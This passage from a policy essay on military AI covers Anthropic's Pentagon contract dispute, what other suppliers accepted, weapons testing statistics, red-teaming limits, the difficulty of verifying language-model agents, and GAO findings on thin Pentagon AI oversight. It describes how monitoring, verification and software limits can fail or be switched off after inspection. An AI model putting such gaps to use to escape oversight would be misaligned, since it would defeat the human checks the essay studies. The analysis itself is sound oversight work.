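This suggests that the supplier should declare the operational design domain and the state should set the action limits. If the Department used the model outside the declared domain, it would need its own test results and would be responsible for the outcome. This arrangement would take account of Anthropic's knowledge without giving the company control over operations. A supplier that believes people will die by mistake, whoever is held responsible, would still object, and should be free not to sign.

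The argument from conscience faces a more serious objection. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so if all of them refused the same use, unelected executives would in effect have settled part of the country's defence policy. The proviso in the third premise answers this objection as long as alternatives exist, as Hegseth said they did. That answer is weaker for a company with a capability that nobody else can match. The government seems to have seen Anthropic's Mythos model that way, because it kept discussing the model with the company after the exclusion, and news reports in the court record describe the National Security Agency starting to use Mythos.

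The financial loss from a refusal also matters. A company that loses a $200 million contract because it will not accept the terms has lost to rivals that will. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue linked to the Department, and several billion dollars in 2026. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation and pointed to reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion. Smaller suppliers could not absorb such a loss. If they learn that an objection can end all their defence business, they will probably keep quiet about a model's weaknesses, and the Department will discover them only when the model is in use.

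### What other suppliers have accepted

Hegseth's January order makes "any lawful use" the Department's standard term. If officials followed the order, the eight companies that agreed in May to deploy AI on classified networks have presumably accepted that term.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the Department to use its models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and an amendment in March added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had refused to give way on the same two subjects, but OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's. It adds little to what the Department already forbids itself, and what it forbids changes whenever the Department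 changes its policy.

The agreement also reportedly includes a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that appeared in the press and later in the California court's record. His view deserves somewhat less weight because he runs a rival company and had just lost the Department's business. If OpenAI operates the layer and the layer can block requests as they arrive, OpenAI would have more technical power over a working military system than Anthropic ever had. Under NSPM-11's assurance clause, that power should concern the Department more than contract wording.

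Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and removed the pledge from its published principles in February 2025. Meta bans military use in the terms for its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, but since November 2024 it has made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Both companies changed their positions without a court order and could change them again. Many of the industry's staff take a different view, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case.

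A published principle binds nobody, so a supplier that wants a legal claim against a customer that breaks its limits needs to put them in the contract. It can use that claim only if it learns of the breach. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it would have learned of a forbidden use only from the Department, a contractor or the press.

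## Who checks that the limits hold

Anthropic had written two bans into its contract, but it could not see whether anyone broke them. Limits on a weapon raise the same difficulty. Before anyone can rely on them, someone has to show three things:

- The limits are the right ones. At the port, fragments from a drone hit inside the permitted sector must not land on the ferry lane.
- The system keeps to them. The gun must not fire outside the sector, after 04:00 or a fifth time.
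- Both stay true when engineers update the software or the enemy brings a new drone.

A system can follow its limits exactly even when the limits are bad. The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles as engineers had written them, and the aircraft met those criteria. A test that only checked whether the software followed its criteria would have found nothing wrong.

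### The stages of testing

Armed forces call the whole process test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the job. The flaw that led Patriot to kill the Tornado's crew was in the specification, so validation would have caught it but verification would not.

Richard and colleagues separate testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system is a separate step that also depends on need, cost and schedule, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it. A commander with no other defence may sensibly field a gun that performs badly in fog, but only if the testers have reported the weakness plainly.

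Testers start with components, for example by giving the recognition model labelled images it did not see in training and counting its errors. Then they connect the model to the radar, the gate and the gun, because parts that work separately can fail when combined. In Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown, automatic mode and launcher standby each worked as designed, but the combination fired a missile nobody had ordered. In operational testing, an ordinary crew uses the system in realistic conditions, with jamming, bad weather and too little sleep. Someone has to keep monitoring the system after it is fielded.

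Problems found late are expensive to fix, so testers should join a programme early. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in December 2025 that Pentagon policies did not fully match leading practice on involving testers early or testing repeatedly, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

### Legal review under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

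The lawyers depend on the testers because they need test data to judge whether a weapon can distinguish a tank from a bus. They review the weapon's expected use, which for an autonomous weapon includes its operating limits. They might clear the port's gun for a seaward sector at night and reject the same gun for use over the town by day. If a commander later widens the sector, the review no longer covers the gun's use, even though the gun itself has not changed.

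Article 36 does not specify how much change turns an approved weapon into a new one, which matters when engineers update software every few weeks. It covers any "means or method of warfare", and lawyers can argue about whether that includes software that only nominates targets. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn which limits the lawyers assumed.

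### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers run the battery *n* times and it never makes a wrong decision. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

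| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten live flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | One in 10 | 3 days |
| 300 | One in 100 | 30 days |
| 3,000 | One in 1,000 | 300 days |
| 60,000 | One in 20,000 | More than 16 years |

The last row is roughly Patriot's record in the 2003 war, when it shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 coalition sorties. That rate was bad enough for the Air Force to take away the batteries' freedom to fire. A battery tested to a bound of one in 1,000 could still have made 41 mistakes over the same 41,000 sorties. The figures also assume no failures during testing. If one failure is allowed, it takes about 4,750 trials to reach a bound of one in 1,000.

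Simulators can run 60,000 trials quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the battery's performance in the simulator. If the simulated fog is too thin, the real failure rate may be much higher.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers fly 100 drones a night for 30 nights. Flights on the same night share weather, crew and equipment. If all 100 flights on a night would succeed or fail together, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 10. With a weak correlation of 0.1 between flights on the same night, a standard correction leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent trials and a bound of just over one in 100.

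Strictly, the count of trial flights starts again with every update. If 3,000 flights take 300 days and engineers release a new version every fortnight, no version will finish its trials. Engineers can replay recorded flights through the new version to catch new mistakes, and fly fresh trials only where something has changed. Keeping the authorisation gate separate from the recognition model also helps. The port's gate is a few hundred lines of code, so testers can analyse all of it and try every boundary, such as a shot at 3.01 kilometres or one second after 04:00. That work stays valid when the model changes, as long as nobody changes the gate, and testers can use the long statistical trials mainly to check whether the model recognises its targets.

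### When the enemy picks the conditions

A pass rate depends on the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the classifier would score 90.7 per cent. Both testers calculated correctly, but neither used a mix that matched the animals the classifier would be used on.

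Testers can fix this for pets by sampling in the right proportions, but not for an enemy, who looks for the conditions in which the system fails. Suppose a battery always fails to recognise slow wooden drones in heavy rain, and these make up one in 10,000 of the encounters its testers expect. A set of 3,000 random trials has a 74 per cent chance of including none. The battery does satisfy a bound of one failure in 1,000 on that mix. But if an enemy discovers the weakness and sends only slow wooden drones in heavy rain, the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to 100 per cent. More trials from the original mix would have tightened the bound, but it still would not have applied to the raid.

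Testers can ask a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to search for such weaknesses. A good team finds them much faster than random trials, but it produces a list of failures rather than a failure rate. A team that finds nothing may have lacked time or imagination. Testers should therefore report the failure rate on a stated mix of test cases separately from how long the red team tried, what it knew and what it found.

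### What testers can claim about an agent

These methods work even less well for agents built on language models. Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. They think agents mainly weaken the argument, because test results, even when accurate, no longer support conclusions about how the agent will behave in service.

An agent is hard to check partly because it works in many steps, and a small early difference can change everything after it. In one scenario, two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, though neither made an error. Errors along such a chain are correlated, so testers who treat them as independent will overstate their certainty.

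Memory causes a different problem. In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It gives the relieving officer both observations and its own inferences without marking which are which. The agent's memory affects what it does next, but the software version hasn't changed, so normal procedures don't prompt a new test.

Testers also save effort by grouping similar cases and trying one from each group. An agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples only the harmless one will miss the dangerous one. Testing is harder when several agents work together, because each can produce a plan that is sound on its own but assumes the troops are in a different place than the other plans do. Richard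 and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims, such as that an agent is safe for use in command. It could support narrower ones if the methods mature:

- The agent can be trusted in one limited role, under stated conditions.
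- Testers can recognise an unsafe plan from its steps, even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out.
- Testers know how much the results vary from one run to the next.

Richard and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning. They did not test an agent, and most of the literature they used predates agents in service. They also left out methods for showing that a person can supervise an agent effectively. This is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to field an agent, because governments rely heavily on human oversight to justify these systems.

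### What GAO found at the Pentagon

Good methods need people to apply them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides the best recent evidence on this. From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
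| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after fielding? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the department's responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |

Every system that picks out targets has some risks. The four offices that had identified none are therefore more worrying than the six that had found some, unless those four had barely begun their projects. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, not a binding instruction, GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR in a report that KJZZ carried.

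GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy requiring the department to speed up, so it does not measure that strategy's effects.

GAO's findings on staffing are firmer. The Responsible AI Division, which is meant to build trust in AI systems through assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to hire during a restructuring. The department had reported 378 AI projects by then. That is 126 for each member of the division's staff, although the armed services and agencies do most of the checking. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports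 that a working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026.

In August 2025 the division's parent office also stopped reporting to the deputy secretary of defense and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to develop technology. According to GAO, the January strategy specified that responsible AI means using models free of supplier policies that may limit lawful military uses. This shifts the term's meaning from checking the department's systems to removing suppliers' limits on them. The NPR report quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing, but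 had not carried them out by 22 October.

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, is stretched too. A separate GAO audit found that in February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track to fielding, as reported in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The services can still test the other programmes, but they are also the customers waiting for those systems.

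### Access and independence

Independent verification means testing or audit by a body that neither built nor operates the system, but the people with the best access to the system are usually its builders or operators.

| Who checks | What they can examine | How independent they are |
|---|---|---|
| The force that uses the system | Missions, logs, crews and secret operating conditions; the model's weights if it holds them | Not very: it wants the system in service |
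| The supplier | Weights, training data and known faults, but rarely the missions | Not very: it wants to sell the system |
| A separate national body | Whatever the law, the ministry or the supplier allows | Fairly, though the same government sets its budget |
| Foreign states | Wreckage, exported copies and what satellites can see | Completely independent of the user, but possibly its enemy |

A system's user can have all the access it needs and still fail to act on what it learns, as the Army failed to act on its pre-war tests of Patriot. A separate body is more likely to push for action, but it may never see the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to OpenAI's Astra but reportedly not to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. GAO can demand records, but in this review it relied on officials' answers and did not run any of the ten systems.

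A state with a sovereign architecture holds the weights and the logs, so it could give its own inspectors better access than any supplier would. It can also shut out everyone else, often for good reasons. A report on where a battery fails would help an enemy attack it. Logs reveal operations, and training images show what the sensors can see. Only the few people with both the clearance and the skill can then do the checking, and many of them gained both by working for the ministry or its contractors.

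Secrecy also prevents outsiders from recognising progress. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems they describe. The charity Action on Armed Violence has taken up the issue in Britain, where *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) lists secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards as threats to human control.

### Why other states can hardly verify a software limit

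Inspectors under a nuclear arms treaty can count missiles and launchers, which are large and take time to build or destroy. But the setting that makes a drone wait for an operator's approval may be one word in a file. If a state had switched off the approval step in 1 per cent of its 10,000 drones, inspectors who examined 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone, by the same arithmetic as the clean trials. But the state could change the setting on all 10,000 the evening after the inspectors left.

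Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of an approved version. A match would show that the files are identical, but not that the approved version does what its owner claims. To check that, inspectors would need to read the code and test the weapon, and no state is likely to let a probable enemy do either. Even if the inspectors came from a friendly state, the owner would worry about what they might learn about its sensors and targets.

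### Proposed remedies

Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making a named person responsible for what remains uncertain. The port battery's approval could lapse after six months, after any model update, or when a new type of drone appears nearby. These rules are easy to write into an order and address the problem of systems that change in service. But commanders at war will keep extending the expiry date unless testers are available, and a three-person office cannot supply them.

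A national inspectorate could have staff with security clearance, a legal right to see the system's weights and logs, and the power to refuse approval. It could publish the number of trials, the date and a broad description of the conditions. Publishing more would help an enemy, but readers could check little with only this information. A government that dislikes the inspectorate's findings can also weaken it without abolishing it, by leaving posts empty.

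States can also have a separate office sign each software version and settings file, and build weapons that reject unsigned files. This protects well against haste and disobedience but does little to reassure other countries, because the office answers to the same government as the officers it checks.

Sealed logs could record which mode was active and who approved an attack. After a disputed strike, investigators whom both sides accept could open them. Such a log might have settled whether an operator chose the Kargu-2's targets in Libya. However, a drone that explodes on its target destroys any log it has not transmitted, and a state that expects the logs to embarrass it can refuse to release any that survive.

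*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls for oversight throughout a system's life and a common legal and ethical framework among states. Shared methods for Article 36 reviews would help countries with few specialists, and allies could recognise each other's tests where the conditions match, but a rival could adopt the same method and keep every result secret.

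A treaty could instead limit features that inspectors can see, such as range, warhead size or where a state bases its weapons. It could also require a radio link, since inspectors can notice when one is missing, as investigators did with the drones used in Zaporizhzhia. But an antenna is weak evidence of human control, because a drone that has one can still attack without anyone's approval.
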